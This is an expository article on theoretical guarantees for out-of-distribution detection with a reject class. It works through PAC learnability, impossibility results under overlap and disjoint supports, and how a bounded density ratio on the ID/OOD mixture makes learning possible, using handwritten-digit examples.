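# Guarantees for out-of-distribution detection with a reject class under bounded density ratios

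## What would it mean to guarantee that unseen classes are recognised?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of spotting inputs that belong to none of the classes in a classifier's training data. The system must also classify ordinary inputs correctly, since one that flagged everything would be useless. Some of the many existing detectors score well on benchmarks, but proofs that a detector must work are much rarer. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives one for a case in which, roughly, the density of the test inputs stays within fixed limits and some available classifier makes no errors. The usefulness of such a proof depends on how we define "work".

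Suppose someone trains a classifier on images of the handwritten digits 0 to 5, then uses it in a post office, where the digits 6 to 9 also appear. The classifier can only output 0 to 5, so it mislabels every new digit. It may well label a 7 as a 1 with high confidence, because many 7s look like 1s. An extra output meaning "unknown" would let the classifier reject the new digits, but the training set contains no examples of them, so it doesn't show which images to reject.

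### The ordinary guarantee

The standard notion of a learning guarantee is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. An unknown probability distribution D generates pairs of an image and its label. The algorithm receives n independent pairs from D and returns one classifier from a fixed collection H, the *hypothesis class*, such as all neural networks of a certain shape. A loss function assigns each prediction a penalty, in the simplest case 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The *risk* of a classifier is its average loss on fresh pairs from D, so under this 0-1 loss it is the error rate.

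H is PAC learnable if there is an algorithm such that, for every tolerance ε > 0 and failure probability δ > 0, some sample size m(ε, δ) is enough for every distribution D. Given at least that many examples, the algorithm must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier whose risk is within ε of the lowest risk in H. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε. A natural algorithm to try is *empirical risk minimisation*, which returns the classifier in H with the lowest average loss on the training sample.

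A short calculation shows why this can succeed. Suppose H is finite and contains a classifier that makes no errors. Empirical risk minimisation then returns a classifier with no training errors. A bad classifier, with true error rate above ε, gets n independent examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The probability that at least one bad classifier in H makes no training errors is therefore at most |H| · e^(−εn), which is at most δ once n reaches ln(|H|/δ)/ε. For a thousand classifiers, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 231 examples are enough. The argument makes no assumption about D, but it requires the inputs on which a bad classifier errs to appear as often in training as in later use.

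Neural networks form infinite classes, so learning theorists replace |H| with a measure of the class's richness. With two labels, this measure is the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*, which is the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way. Suppose each image is reduced to a single number, the share of its pixels that carry ink, and H contains the classifiers that output "yes" inside some interval and "no" outside it. Intervals can produce all four labellings of two points but not all eight labellings of three, because no interval contains the outer two points and leaves out the middle one. The VC dimension of H is therefore 2. For two-label problems under 0-1 loss, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

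With more than two labels, the *Natarajan dimension* replaces the VC dimension. The Natarajan dimension is the size of the largest set of points that can each be given two candidate labels so that, for every way of choosing one candidate at each point, H contains a classifier that outputs those choices. With only two labels, it equals the VC dimension. For example, using the same ink measurement, H could consist of the classifiers that cut the line in two places and answer "1" on the left, "0" in the middle and "unknown" on the right. If the left of two points has the candidates "1" and "0" and the right one has "0" and "unknown", suitable cuts produce all four combinations. Three points would need a fourth label further to the right, so the Natarajan dimension is 2.

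### Adding the class "unknown"

The test images now include the 6s to 9s again. Fang and colleagues model this with two distributions. The in-distribution (ID) distribution D_in generates images of the known classes with their labels, and the OOD distribution D_out generates images of everything else. At test time a share α of the inputs comes from D_out and the rest from D_in. Such a pair, mixed in some proportion, is a *domain*. The known classes have the labels 1 to K, and every OOD input has the same correct label, K+1, the *reject class*, so the classifier need not tell an 8 from a 9. In the post office K is 6, and the seventh label means "unknown", not the digit 7. *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) had already pooled all unseen classes into one, under the older name of open-set learning.

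With ℓ for the loss function, a classifier h then has two separate risks:

R_in(h) = the expected value of ℓ(h(x), y) for labelled inputs (x, y) from D_in

R_out(h) = the expected value of ℓ(h(x), K+1) for inputs x from D_out

These are the *ID risk* and the *OOD risk*. The *α-risk* is their weighted average:

R_α(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h)

If α is the true share of OOD inputs, the α-risk is the expected loss at test time. Otherwise, α is the weight someone chooses to give the unseen classes.

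Suppose a cautious classifier receives 1,000 images of the digits 0 to 5. It labels 930 correctly, gives 30 the wrong digit and calls 40 "unknown". Under 0-1 loss, the last two groups all count as errors, so its ID risk is 0.07. It calls three quarters of the 6s to 9s "unknown" and labels the rest as known digits, so its OOD risk is 0.25. If a fifth of all images are OOD, its α-risk is 0.8 × 0.07 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.106.

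A closed classifier never outputs "unknown". It guesses on the 40 images that the cautious classifier rejected and gets 30 right, so its ID risk is only 0.04, but its OOD risk is 1. At α = 0.2 its α-risk is 0.232, more than twice the cautious classifier's. At α = 0.01 the closed classifier has the lower α-risk, 0.050 compared with 0.072. The two α-risks are equal when about 3.8 per cent of the inputs are OOD.

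### A reject class is not a reject option

An older body of work, easily confused with out-of-distribution detection, also lets classifiers decline to answer. It goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied how a recogniser should trade errors against rejections. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) sets out a version in which a wrong label has a loss of 1, a right one has a loss of 0, and abstaining has a fixed loss c below 0.5. The best policy, Chow's rule, is to output the most probable label if its probability exceeds 1 − c and otherwise to abstain. If c is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. For a smudged image that is a 3 with probability 0.7 and a 5 with probability 0.3, the best choice is therefore to abstain, since guessing "3" has an average loss of 0.3 and abstaining has a loss of 0.2.

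Under this *reject option*, no input has "reject" as its true label. Abstaining limits the loss from mistakes, and it carries the same penalty whatever the true digit is. With a reject class, by contrast, "unknown" is the right answer for some inputs and an error for others.

| Input | Output | Loss with a reject class (0-1 loss) | Loss with a reject option (c = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a smudged 3 | "3" | 0 | 0 |
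| a smudged 3 | "5" | 1 | 1 |
| a smudged 3 | reject | 1 | 0.2 |
| a clear 7 | "1" | 1 | undefined: the true label is not among the classes |
| a clear 7 | reject | 0 | undefined: the true label is not among the classes |

The difference is easy to miss in the notation. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), for instance, also adds a rejection symbol to the label space. This symbol is only ever an output, but it looks just like K+1.

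Chow's rule can also miss the clear 7, because a network with six outputs spreads its probabilities over the digits 0 to 5 and can put 0.95 on "1". In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish *ambiguity rejection*, for inputs that could plausibly carry several labels, from *novelty rejection*, for inputs very unlike the training data. They point out that a model of how labels depend on inputs supports only ambiguity rejection, because novelty depends on how densely the training data cover a region. The literature on the reject option therefore includes work on unfamiliar inputs, but researchers usually judge methods by the trade-off between accuracy on the accepted inputs and coverage, the share of inputs that the model accepts. Fang and colleagues observe that the existing theory of the reject option mostly concerns how rejection rules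 affect the ID risk. A guarantee for OOD detection must also control the OOD risk.

### The definition

What Fang and colleagues call *learnability* carries the PAC idea over to domains. Fix a hypothesis class H whose members may output K+1, and fix a set of domains. OOD detection is learnable in that set if there is one algorithm A, and one sequence ε(n) that falls to zero as n grows, such that for every domain D in the set

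E[ R_D(A(S)) − inf R_D(h) ] ≤ ε(n).

Here S is a training sample of n labelled inputs from D_in alone, and A(S) is the classifier that the algorithm returns. R_D is the risk at the domain's own OOD share, "inf" is the lowest risk that classifiers in H can reach or approach, and E averages over the random draw of the sample. The difference in the brackets is the *excess risk*. If α is zero in every domain, the definition reduces to ordinary PAC learning.

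Almost all the difficulty comes from the order of the quantifiers. The designer must fix the algorithm and the rate ε(n) before the domain is chosen, so they cannot tune the method to the digits 6 to 9 and then claim success for letters. The training sample comes from D_in, while the risk includes D_out. The 2021 paper on open-set learning used a looser notion, "almost" PAC learnability, which tolerates a small remaining error, fixed in advance, and lets the necessary sample size depend on the distribution. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, ignore the known digits' labels and consider only whether an input is ID or OOD. They distinguish *uniform* learnability, the kind defined above, where one sample size works for all domains, from *non-uniform* learnability, where the algorithm may keep drawing examples until it stops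 by itself, with no limit fixed in advance.

This guarantee bounds the expected excess risk by ε(n) and has no δ, but when losses are bounded, it is equivalent to a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ. Excess risk is never negative, so by Markov's inequality the probability that it reaches ε is at most ε(n)/ε. This is at most δ once n is large enough that ε(n) ≤ εδ. (The proof in the 2024 paper reverses the inequalities that select this n, but the result still holds.) For example, if ε(n) is 1/√n, a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05 require 1/√n ≤ 0.005, or at least 40,000 examples. Conversely, if the excess risk stays below ε with probability 1 − δ and no single loss exceeds M, the expected excess risk is at most ε + Mδ, which shrinks to zero along with ε and δ.

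The definition of "learnable" compares A(S) with the best classifier in H, which may be poor. Suppose H contains only closed classifiers, which never output "unknown". Under 0-1 loss they all have an OOD risk of exactly 1, so the excess OOD risk is always zero. OOD detection is then learnable whenever ordinary classification is, even though no 7 is ever recognised. A guarantee on excess risk guarantees recognition only if H contains a good classifier, which is one reason the assumption of an error-free classifier matters so much to the theory.

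### The unknown share of unseen classes

The post office does not know in advance how many 6s to 9s will arrive, and it cannot estimate this from the training sample, because every image in the sample is ID. Yet whether the cautious classifier or the closed one is better depends entirely on α. If H contains only those two, returning the closed one leaves an excess risk of 0.126 at α = 0.2, and returning the cautious one leaves 0.022 at α = 0.01. Choosing between them by coin toss leaves some excess risk at both values, and training on more images of the digits 0 to 5 does not reduce it.

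Fang and colleagues therefore define *strong learnability*, which requires the same inequality for every α from 0 to 1, with the same algorithm and the same ε(n):

E[ R_α(A(S)) − inf R_α(h) ] ≤ ε(n) for all α in [0, 1].

An algorithm that meets this requirement does nearly as well as possible on the known digits (α = 0), on the unseen ones (α = 1) and on any mixture of the two.

Strong learnability demands no more than plain learnability if the set of domains contains all remixes of each domain, meaning the same D_in and D_out combined in every proportion with OOD share α below 1. For any domain and any such α, the remix with OOD share α is in the set, so the plain definition covers it. The remix's training samples come from the same D_in, so the algorithm returns the same classifiers as for the original domain, and the plain inequality for the remix is identical to the strong inequality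 for the original domain at α.

That leaves α = 1, which no domain in the set has, so we take the limit as α approaches 1. The algorithm's expected α-risk is a weighted average of its expected ID and OOD risks, so it tends to the expected OOD risk. The lowest α-risk in H also tends to the lowest OOD risk. Its limit cannot be lower, because any classifier's α-risk is at least α times its OOD risk, and it cannot be higher, because a classifier with nearly the lowest OOD risk has an α-risk that tends to its OOD risk. The inequality therefore also holds at α = 1. Any set of domains can be enlarged to include all its remixes, and strong learnability in the original set is equivalent to plain learnability in the enlarged one. Fang and colleagues accordingly restrict attention to sets that contain every proportion. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022), the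 earlier conference version of their work, had already proved this equivalence.

Garov and Chaudhuri show that knowing α makes no difference to learnability in the *realizable* case, where for every domain H contains classifiers whose risk is zero or arbitrarily close to it. Suppose an algorithm works for one known α strictly between 0 and 1. Running it until the α-risk is at most ε · min{α, 1 − α} (their proof divides by the minimum where it should multiply) ensures that the ID risk and the OOD risk are each at most ε, because both terms of the α-risk are non-negative. Every mixture of the two risks is then also at most ε. With α = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, for example, an α-risk of at most 0.01 forces the ID risk to be at most 0.0125 and the OOD risk at most 0.05. The argument fails without realizability because, as with the two-member class above, the classifiers that are nearly best at one α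 may all differ from those that are nearly best at another.

### Why the guarantee needs a set of domains

Ordinary PAC learning places no restriction on D. It doesn't need one because, as the calculation with the finite class shows, a classifier that often errs in use will, with high probability, also err on the training sample, which rules it out. This doesn't hold for errors on unseen classes. A classifier that is correct on the digits 0 to 5 but labels every 7 as a 1 will fit a training sample containing only the digits 0 to 5 with probability 1, however large the sample is.

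Two domains with the same D_in thus produce the same training data, however much their OOD distributions differ. In one post office the unexpected inputs are 6s to 9s, and in another they are capital letters, including O, which many people write just like a zero. The algorithm returns the same classifier for both offices. If that classifier labels round loops "0", it is right in the first office but accepts every letter O as a zero in the second. If it labels them "unknown", it rejects the real zeros too.

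The set of domains in the definition, called the *uncertainty set*, specifies which offices count. The designer may build the algorithm around this set but does not know which domain in it the algorithm will face. Garov and Chaudhuri describe this as a worst-case standard, as if an adversary picked the domain after seeing the algorithm. A good score in a test on 6s to 9s concerns a single domain and guarantees nothing about the others. For a fixed H, a guarantee for one uncertainty set also holds for every subset of it, and an impossibility proof for one set also applies to every set that contains it.

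Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm succeeds if the uncertainty set contains all domains, except for trivial hypothesis classes such as the one with only closed classifiers. Any positive result therefore requires specifying the uncertainty set. Their set contains domains for which an equal mixture of ID and OOD inputs has a density between 1/b and b relative to a fixed reference measure μ, for some number b. Because the mixture stays equal whatever share of unseen digits the post office actually receives, the condition can hold for every proportion at once, and the equivalence for unknown α applies.

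## Why is no guarantee possible without limits on the test data?

No classifier can tell a handwritten 0 from a letter O that looks identical. Such overlap means no guarantee can hold for all domains, and excluding it is not enough to make a guarantee possible.

### One image, two correct labels

Suppose there are only three images: a is a clear digit 1, c is a round loop and e is a clear letter E. Half of the ID inputs are a and half are c, whose correct label there is "0". Half of the OOD inputs are c, where the loop is a letter O, and half are e. H contains every way of labelling the three images, and the loss is 0-1.

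A sensible classifier gives a the label "1" and e the label "unknown", which leaves only c to decide. Labelling c "0" gives an ID risk of 0 and an OOD risk of ½, so the α-risk is α/2. Labelling it "unknown" gives an ID risk of ½ and an OOD risk of 0, so the α-risk is (1 − α)/2. The label "0" is therefore better when α is below ½, and "unknown" is better when it is above ½.

Let p be the probability, over the random draw of the training sample, that the algorithm returns a classifier that labels c "0". The sample comes from D_in alone, so p is the same for every α. The expected excess risk is then at least (1 − p)(1 − 2α)/2 for α below ½, and at least p(2α − 1)/2 for α above ½. As α approaches 0 and 1, these bounds approach (1 − p)/2 and p/2. The two limits add up to ½, so one of them is at least ¼. Labelling c by a fair coin toss gives an expected excess risk of exactly ¼ at both extremes,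 and 0.15 at α = 0.2 and α = 0.8. More training images do not help, just as they do not help in choosing between the cautious and the closed classifier.

### The linear condition

In a graph of the lowest achievable α-risk against α, the three images produce a tent, which rises from 0 to ¼ at α = ½ and falls back to 0. The algorithm's own expected α-risk, for a given sample size, is a straight line, because the expected ID and OOD risks that it averages do not depend on α. If the algorithm succeeds at every α, its straight lines approach the graph of the lowest α-risk as the sample grows. Straight lines cannot approach a tent, so the lowest α-risk must itself be a straight line:

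inf R_α(h) = (1 − α) · inf R_in(h) + α · inf R_out(h) for all α in [0, 1).

Fang and colleagues call this the *linear condition*. They prove that when the uncertainty set contains all proportions, OOD detection is learnable only if the condition holds for every domain in the set.

The left side is never smaller than the right, because the left uses one classifier for both kinds of input, while the right uses the best classifier for each. Equality therefore means that a single classifier can be nearly best at both. If the condition holds and a classifier's α-risk at α = ½ is within ε of the lowest, its excess ID risk and excess OOD risk are each at most 2ε, because they average to at most ε and neither can be negative.

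When D_in and D_out are fixed and only the proportion α varies, the linear condition is also sufficient. The algorithm can ignore its data and, for sample size n, return a fixed classifier whose ID and OOD risks are both within 2/n of their lowest possible values. This is not a practical method, because the designer has to know both distributions. In the three-image example, even a designer who knows both exactly cannot avoid an excess risk of ¼, only because α is unknown.

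The argument depends on the designer not knowing α. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that OOD detection can be learnable despite overlap when the designer knows α. If α is 0.2, the designer labels c "0" and reaches the lowest possible α-risk, 0.1. They also doubt that it makes sense to score a detector on inputs like c, whose status is random even to someone who knows the domain completely. Any later classifier would treat two identical loops alike anyway. However, changing the score would change the definition of success. Under the current definition, overlap leaves every classifier with a positive risk at each α strictly between 0 and 1, so a domain with overlap is never realizable.

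### The set of all domains

The same reasoning works for continuous data. Two distributions overlap if both have positive density, relative to some common measure ν, on a set of positive ν-measure. Then, for some number m, both densities are at least 1/m on a subset A that also has positive measure. Any label a classifier gives to a point in A is wrong for either the ID or the OOD inputs at that point, so under 0-1 loss its α-risk is at least min{α, 1 − α} · ν(A)/m. With the three images, ν counts points, A contains only c and m is 2, so this bound is exactly the tent. If H contains classifiers with ID risk arbitrarily close to 0 and others with OOD risk arbitrarily close to 0, the right side of the linear condition is 0. The left side is positive, so the condition fails.

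OOD detection is not learnable in the set of all domains if H contains two classifiers that disagree about whether to reject some input x. The proof places all the ID mass and all the OOD mass on x, and gives the ID mass the label that the accepting classifier assigns to x. An algorithm that accepts x with probability p then has an expected excess ID risk of at least 1 − p and an expected excess OOD risk of p, so one of them is at least ½. The theorem therefore applies to every H except those whose classifiers all reject the same inputs. Fang and colleagues first published it at NeurIPS in 2022.

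A guarantee for all domains would have to cover even an absurd domain with only one possible image. Milder overlap may be common. Fang and colleagues suggest that it occurs in some "near-OOD" tasks, where the known and unseen classes resemble each other. A standard example uses CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with different classes.

Under some loss functions, overlap does not rule out a guarantee. Fang and colleagues conjecture that some overlapping domains are harmless when there are several known classes, because the known classes may also overlap with one another. For example, suppose that rejecting a known digit gives a loss of 0.2 instead of 1, and that a smudged image, when it is ID, is equally often a 3 and a 5. Guessing either digit then gives an average loss of 0.5, so "unknown" is the best output for the smudge whether it is ID or OOD. One classifier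 can therefore be best at both tasks, and the linear condition holds.

### Disjoint supports do not suffice

One response is to exclude overlap between D_in and D_out. The *support* of a distribution is the smallest closed set that contains all its probability. The *separate space* is the set of all domains in which the supports of D_in and D_out share no points.

The classifiers that reduce each image to its share of ink show why this isn't enough. Suppose there is one known class, and each classifier in H accepts the inputs inside some interval and rejects the rest. Half of the known digits have 10 per cent ink and half have 30 per cent, while all unseen digits have 20 per cent. The supports are disjoint, but any interval that contains 10 and 30 per cent also contains 20 per cent. A classifier with an ID risk of 0 therefore has an OOD risk of 1, and one with an OOD risk of 0 has an ID risk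 of at least ½. At α = ½ the lowest α-risk is ¼, while the linear condition requires 0. An algorithm that accepts 20 per cent ink with probability q has an expected OOD risk of q and an expected ID risk of at least (1 − q)/2, so the larger of the two is at least ⅓.

Fang and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for a large family of hypothesis classes. No algorithm learns OOD detection in the separate space if H meets three conditions:

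- The accept-or-reject rules in H have a finite VC dimension.
- For every input, at least one classifier in H rejects it.
- There is no finite limit on how many inputs a classifier in H can accept.

These conditions are mild, since neural networks with a fixed, suitable architecture usually satisfy them when the input space is infinite. The first is a surprising obstacle because ordinary two-label learning requires it.

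The proof generalises the example with intervals. Let v be the VC dimension of H, and choose v + 2 points that some classifier g in H accepts. There are 2^(v+2) patterns of accepting or rejecting these points. The Sauer–Shelah lemma limits how many patterns a class of VC dimension v can produce, and it implies that H misses at least v + 3 of them. Intervals, for example, have v = 2 and produce 11 of the 16 patterns on four points. H produces the pattern that accepts every point, because g does, and only one pattern rejects every point. So at least one missing pattern accepts some of the points and rejects others.

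Now let the accepted points in that pattern be the ID inputs, all equally likely, with the labels that g gives them. For each rejected point, there is a domain with this D_in and all the OOD mass on that point. The algorithm receives the same training data in all these domains. In each domain, some classifier in H rejects the single OOD point, so the lowest OOD risk is 0, and a successful algorithm must reject that point with probability tending to 1. The lowest ID risk is also 0, because of g, so the algorithm must accept every ID point with probability tending to 1. Since there are only finitely many points, with a large enough sample the algorithm would sometimes do all of this at once. It would then return a classifier with the missing pattern, which H does not contain.

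The difficulty here comes from the limits of H, so a richer class might help. Fang and colleagues show how rich it has to be when there are finitely many possible inputs and one known class. If H contains the classifier that accepts everything and can reject each input, OOD detection is learnable in the separate space exactly when H contains every accept-or-reject rule, except perhaps the one that rejects everything. The algorithm in their proof accepts only the inputs that appeared in training. Its OOD risk is 0, and its expected ID risk is at most |X|/(e·n), where |X| is the number of possible inputs, n is the number of training examples, and e is about 2.718. There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, so the bound is vacuous until the training sample contains more than 10²³⁵ images.

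### Richer classes and longer training

With infinitely many possible inputs and no limits on the test data, no guarantee is possible even if the hypothesis class contains every classifier. Garov and Chaudhuri first show this for algorithms with a fixed sample size N. Choose 3N inputs, and let a random 2N of them be equally likely ID inputs and the other N equally likely OOD inputs. A sample of N examples contains at most N of the ID inputs, so at least N ID inputs remain unseen, and the algorithm cannot distinguish them from the N OOD inputs. Rejecting everything outside the sample misclassifies at least half of the ID mass, while accepting it all misclassifies all the OOD mass. Mixing the two policies is no better on average, so some choice of the 2N inputs gives an expected α-risk of at least min{α, (1 − α)/2}, which is 0.2 at α = 0.2.

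Garov and Chaudhuri prove that, in the separate space, a learner cannot avoid this problem even by sampling until it has seen nearly everything, which non-uniform learnability permits. This holds even if the algorithm knows α and may return any classifier.

Their proof uses real numbers as inputs. In the starting domain, the ID inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and every OOD input is the number 2. The algorithm eventually stops, so for some number M, it stops within M draws with probability at least 1 − δ.

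We can construct a second domain by choosing a number y between 0 and 1, removing the ID mass from a gap of width ε around y, and moving that mass to the number 3. In this domain, every OOD input is y. The supports are disjoint because no ID inputs remain in the gap. But M draws from the original uniform distribution all miss the gap with probability (1 − ε)^M, which is at least 1 − Mε. If M is 1,000 and ε is 0.00001, this probability is about 99 per cent. When they do all miss it, the samples could equally have come from the second domain, so the algorithm returns the same classifier for both.

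Suppose the algorithm's expected α-risk is at most λ in every domain. In the domain with the gap, accepting y adds α to the α-risk, so the algorithm can accept y with probability at most λ/α. The same limit must hold in the uniform domain, apart from small terms that vanish with ε and δ. The gap could be anywhere, so the limit applies to every y between 0 and 1. On average, then, the algorithm accepts at most a share λ/α of the interval. Its expected ID risk in the uniform domain is therefore at least 1 − λ/α, and its α-risk at least (1 − α)(1 − λ/α). Since this is also at most λ, rearranging gives

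λ ≥ α(1 − α).

At α = 0.2 the floor is 0.16, and at α = 0.5 it is 0.25.

The construction supports a stronger lower bound on the α-risk. In a domain with a tiny gap, a fresh ID input and the OOD input y both look to the algorithm like unsampled points of the interval. If the algorithm accepts a share v of the interval on average, its α-risk, averaged over the possible positions of y, is about (1 − α)(1 − v) + αv, which is never less than the smaller of α and 1 − α. Without using the training data, accepting every input gives an α-risk of exactly α, and rejecting every input gives exactly 1 − α. In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on the better of these two rules.

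### A simple class and a false conjecture

Every domain in this proof has an error-free classifier, which accepts 3 and every number between 0 and 1 except y. (The paper's printed class omits 3, but the classifier has to accept 3 because ID inputs occur there.) In the starting domain, any such classifier has a risk of 0 because a single number has probability 0 under a uniform distribution.

The class of all these classifiers, one for each y, has a VC dimension of 1, because any single number between 0 and 1 can be accepted or rejected by some classifier in the class, but none of them rejects two at once. Restricting H to this class does not help the algorithm, because the lowest risk was already 0 in every domain. OOD detection is still impossible, even though the supports are disjoint, the realizability assumption holds, and H is about as simple as a nontrivial class can be.

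Garov and Chaudhuri use this example to refute the 2022 conference paper's conjecture that, if H is PAC learnable in the ordinary sense, OOD detection is learnable exactly when the *compatibility condition* holds. This condition requires that, for each ID distribution, a single classifier in H be nearly best on that distribution and on every OOD distribution that the uncertainty set pairs with it. It is stronger than the linear condition, which considers one OOD distribution at a time.

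The refutation needs a small repair because Garov and Chaudhuri state the compatibility condition in a weaker form, which allows a different classifier for each domain. They also let y lie anywhere in its gap, so many OOD distributions share one ID distribution. No classifier in the class rejects all of these points, so the original condition fails. If y is always the midpoint of its gap, however, each ID distribution has only one partner and the original condition holds. The impossibility proof still works because it needs only one narrow gap around each y, so the conjecture is false.

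### Too many ways to continue the data

In the repaired example, D_in determines D_out, since anyone who knows exactly where the gap is also knows y. But a finite sample does not determine D_in, because there is always space between the sampled points for infinitely many gaps, each with a different unseen class inside it. If the uncertainty set contains only finitely many ID distributions, a learner with enough data can tell them apart. For that case, Fang and colleagues prove that the compatibility condition is necessary and sufficient, provided that the input space is bounded.

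Knowing D_in exactly doesn't help either if the OOD distribution can be anything. *GradPCA* (2025), a paper about a practical detector, includes a short theorem showing that for any fixed detector and any ID distribution, some OOD distribution makes the detector no better than random guessing. For example, if all the OOD mass is on an input that the detector accepts, the detector misses every OOD input. If ID and OOD inputs are equally common, it is then right at most half the time.

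To make learning possible, an assumption must therefore limit how much OOD mass can lie in regions too small to detect from the sample. Requiring the distributions to have densities is not enough, because, as Garov and Chaudhuri note, their construction also works when the OOD inputs are spread over a narrow gap instead of sitting on a single point. A numerical limit on the density rules out this construction. If the OOD density could never exceed 20, a gap of width 0.00001 could contain at most 0.02 per cent of the OOD inputs.

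## What exactly does the density-ratio bound restrict?

Fang and colleagues assume both upper and lower limits on density, and their assumption covers ID as well as OOD inputs.

### The definition

A *measure* assigns a size to every region of the input space, as length does on a line. Fang and colleagues fix one measure μ as the reference and take an equal mixture of ID and OOD inputs, ½D_in + ½D_out. The mixture has density f relative to μ if integrating f over any region, with sizes given by μ, yields the probability of that region. A domain satisfies the bound b if

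1/b ≤ f(x) ≤ b for every x in the support of μ.

Under the bound, the mixture gives every region a probability between 1/b and b times its size under μ. A *density-based space* is a set of domains that satisfy this bound for the same μ and b. If the space contains a domain, it also contains every domain that mixes the same ID and OOD distributions in a different proportion.

Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and μ is length. The ID inputs are uniform between 0.2 and 0.6, and the OOD inputs are uniform over the rest. The ID density is 1/0.4 = 2.5 and the OOD density is 1/0.6, or about 1.667. The mixture weights each density by half, so f is 1.25 between 0.2 and 0.6 and about 0.833 elsewhere. The upper limit requires b to be at least 1.25 and the lower limit requires it to be at least 1/0.833 = 1.2, so the smallest possible b is 1.25.

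The supports of D_in and D_out both contain the points 0.2 and 0.6, so this domain is not in the separate space. Two closed sets that together fill an interval must share at least one point. The argument below only requires the overlap between ID and OOD inputs to have probability 0, which is true of these two points.

The bound implies that the total size of μ is finite, which Fang and colleagues list as a separate assumption in their learning theorem. If the total size is M, a density of at least 1/b gives a total probability of at least M/b. This cannot exceed 1, so M is at most b. So μ cannot be length on the whole real line, even for bell-curve data. In their proof, Fang and colleagues rescale μ to a total size of 1. Because M lies between 1/b and b, this can raise the bound from b to at most b². From here on, μ has a total size of 1.

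The bound alone does not keep ID and OOD inputs apart. If D_in and D_out both equal μ, then f is 1 everywhere and b takes its lowest possible value, 1, yet no classifier can tell the two kinds of input apart. So it matters that a density-based space may consist of only *some* of the domains that satisfy the bound. The set of all of them includes cases like this one, which the realizability assumption has to exclude.

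### Test data may lie where training data never occur

Elsewhere in machine learning, "bounded density ratio" usually refers to an assumption about *covariate shift*, where the distribution of inputs changes between training and use but the correct label for any given input does not. The density ratio r(x) is the test density at x divided by the training density at x. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing work assumes either that r has an upper bound or that the learner knows r exactly.

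If r never exceeds B, the test risk of a classifier h is at most B times its risk on the training distribution, because the test risk is the average of r(x) · ℓ(h(x), y) over that distribution. Suppose a sixth of the training digits are 1s, but half of the digits at a new post office are. If no image could be two different digits, r is 3 for the 1s and 0.6 for the other digits. A classifier with an error rate of 2 per cent on the training distribution then errs on at most 6 per cent of the new office's digits, and on exactly 6 per cent if all its errors are on 1s.

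A learner can also use r to reweight the training examples, so that images that are common at the new office count for more. In *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025), the learner can estimate r from labelled training data and unlabelled test data. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that, if no single loss exceeds C, a poor estimate of r causes an error in the test risk of at most C times the average error in r over the training distribution.

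None of this helps with unseen classes. In the interval example, if a fifth of the test inputs are OOD, the test density at 0.4 is 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. The training density there is 2.5, so r is 0.8. At 0.8, the test density is about 0.33 and the training density is 0, so r is infinite. No bound B exists, although b is only 1.25. Reweighting cannot help either, because the training set contains no 7s to give more weight to.

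Work on covariate shift rules out this case by assumption. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023), for example, assumes that the supports of the training and test inputs overlap. Other researchers allow r to grow without limit. If the training inputs follow a standard bell curve and the test inputs follow that curve shifted one unit to the right, r is e^(x − ½), which has no maximum but is finite at every x. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) reports that the tail of r (how often it takes very large values) is then crucial to whether low risk on the training distribution carries over to the test distribution. Even when r is unbounded, every test input must still come from a region where training data can occur.

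If the unseen classes did fall in such a region, r could be finite. But the other assumption of covariate shift would fail, because the correct label of a round loop would no longer always be "0".

### What the two limits forbid

The density f is the average of the ID density and the OOD density. Since neither can be negative, f ≤ b implies that each is at most 2b. If ID and OOD inputs do not overlap, one of the densities is 0 at almost every input, so f ≥ 1/b implies that the other is at least 2/b there.

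The upper limit prevents OOD inputs from concentrating in a tiny region. A region of size s can contain at most a fraction 2bs of them, so if μ is length, no single point can have any OOD mass. The cap of 20 on the OOD density, which made a gap of width 0.00001 harmless, corresponds to b = 10.

The lower limit prevents ID inputs from being too rare to sample. A part of the known region with size s contains at least 2s/b of the ID inputs. With b = 10 and s = 0.05, this minimum is 1 per cent, and the probability that 1,000 training examples all miss that part is at most about 0.00004. The bound would be violated if an unusual way of writing a 4 took up much of the known region but almost never occurred.

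The upper limit rules out the counterexample with VC dimension 1, in which every OOD input equals the same number y, inside a narrow gap in the ID data. A different μ could give y a positive size, but that size would have to be at least 1/(2b) because half of the mixture's probability is on y. The sizes add up to at most 1, so at most 2b values of y can satisfy the limit, while the impossibility proof needs every y between 0 and 1.

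The lower limit also excludes the original counterexample, because neither ID nor OOD inputs occur in the rest of the gap, but it would not be enough alone. Suppose μ is uniform on two intervals, from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. In the starting domain, ID inputs are uniform on the first interval and OOD inputs on the second. In every other domain, the ID inputs leave a narrow gap somewhere in the first interval, half of the OOD inputs fall in that gap, and the other half are still between 2 and 3. The density f is never below ½, but for any sample size some gaps are too narrow to notice, so the impossibility argument still works.

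Adding the upper limit prevents this. The gap contains a quarter of the mixture's probability, so its size under μ is at least 1/(4b). Because μ is spread over two intervals, this corresponds to a length of at least 1/(2b), or 0.05 when b = 10. If there were no gap, the probability that 200 training examples all miss a given stretch of this width would be less than 1 in 25,000, so an empty stretch this wide is real evidence of an unseen class.

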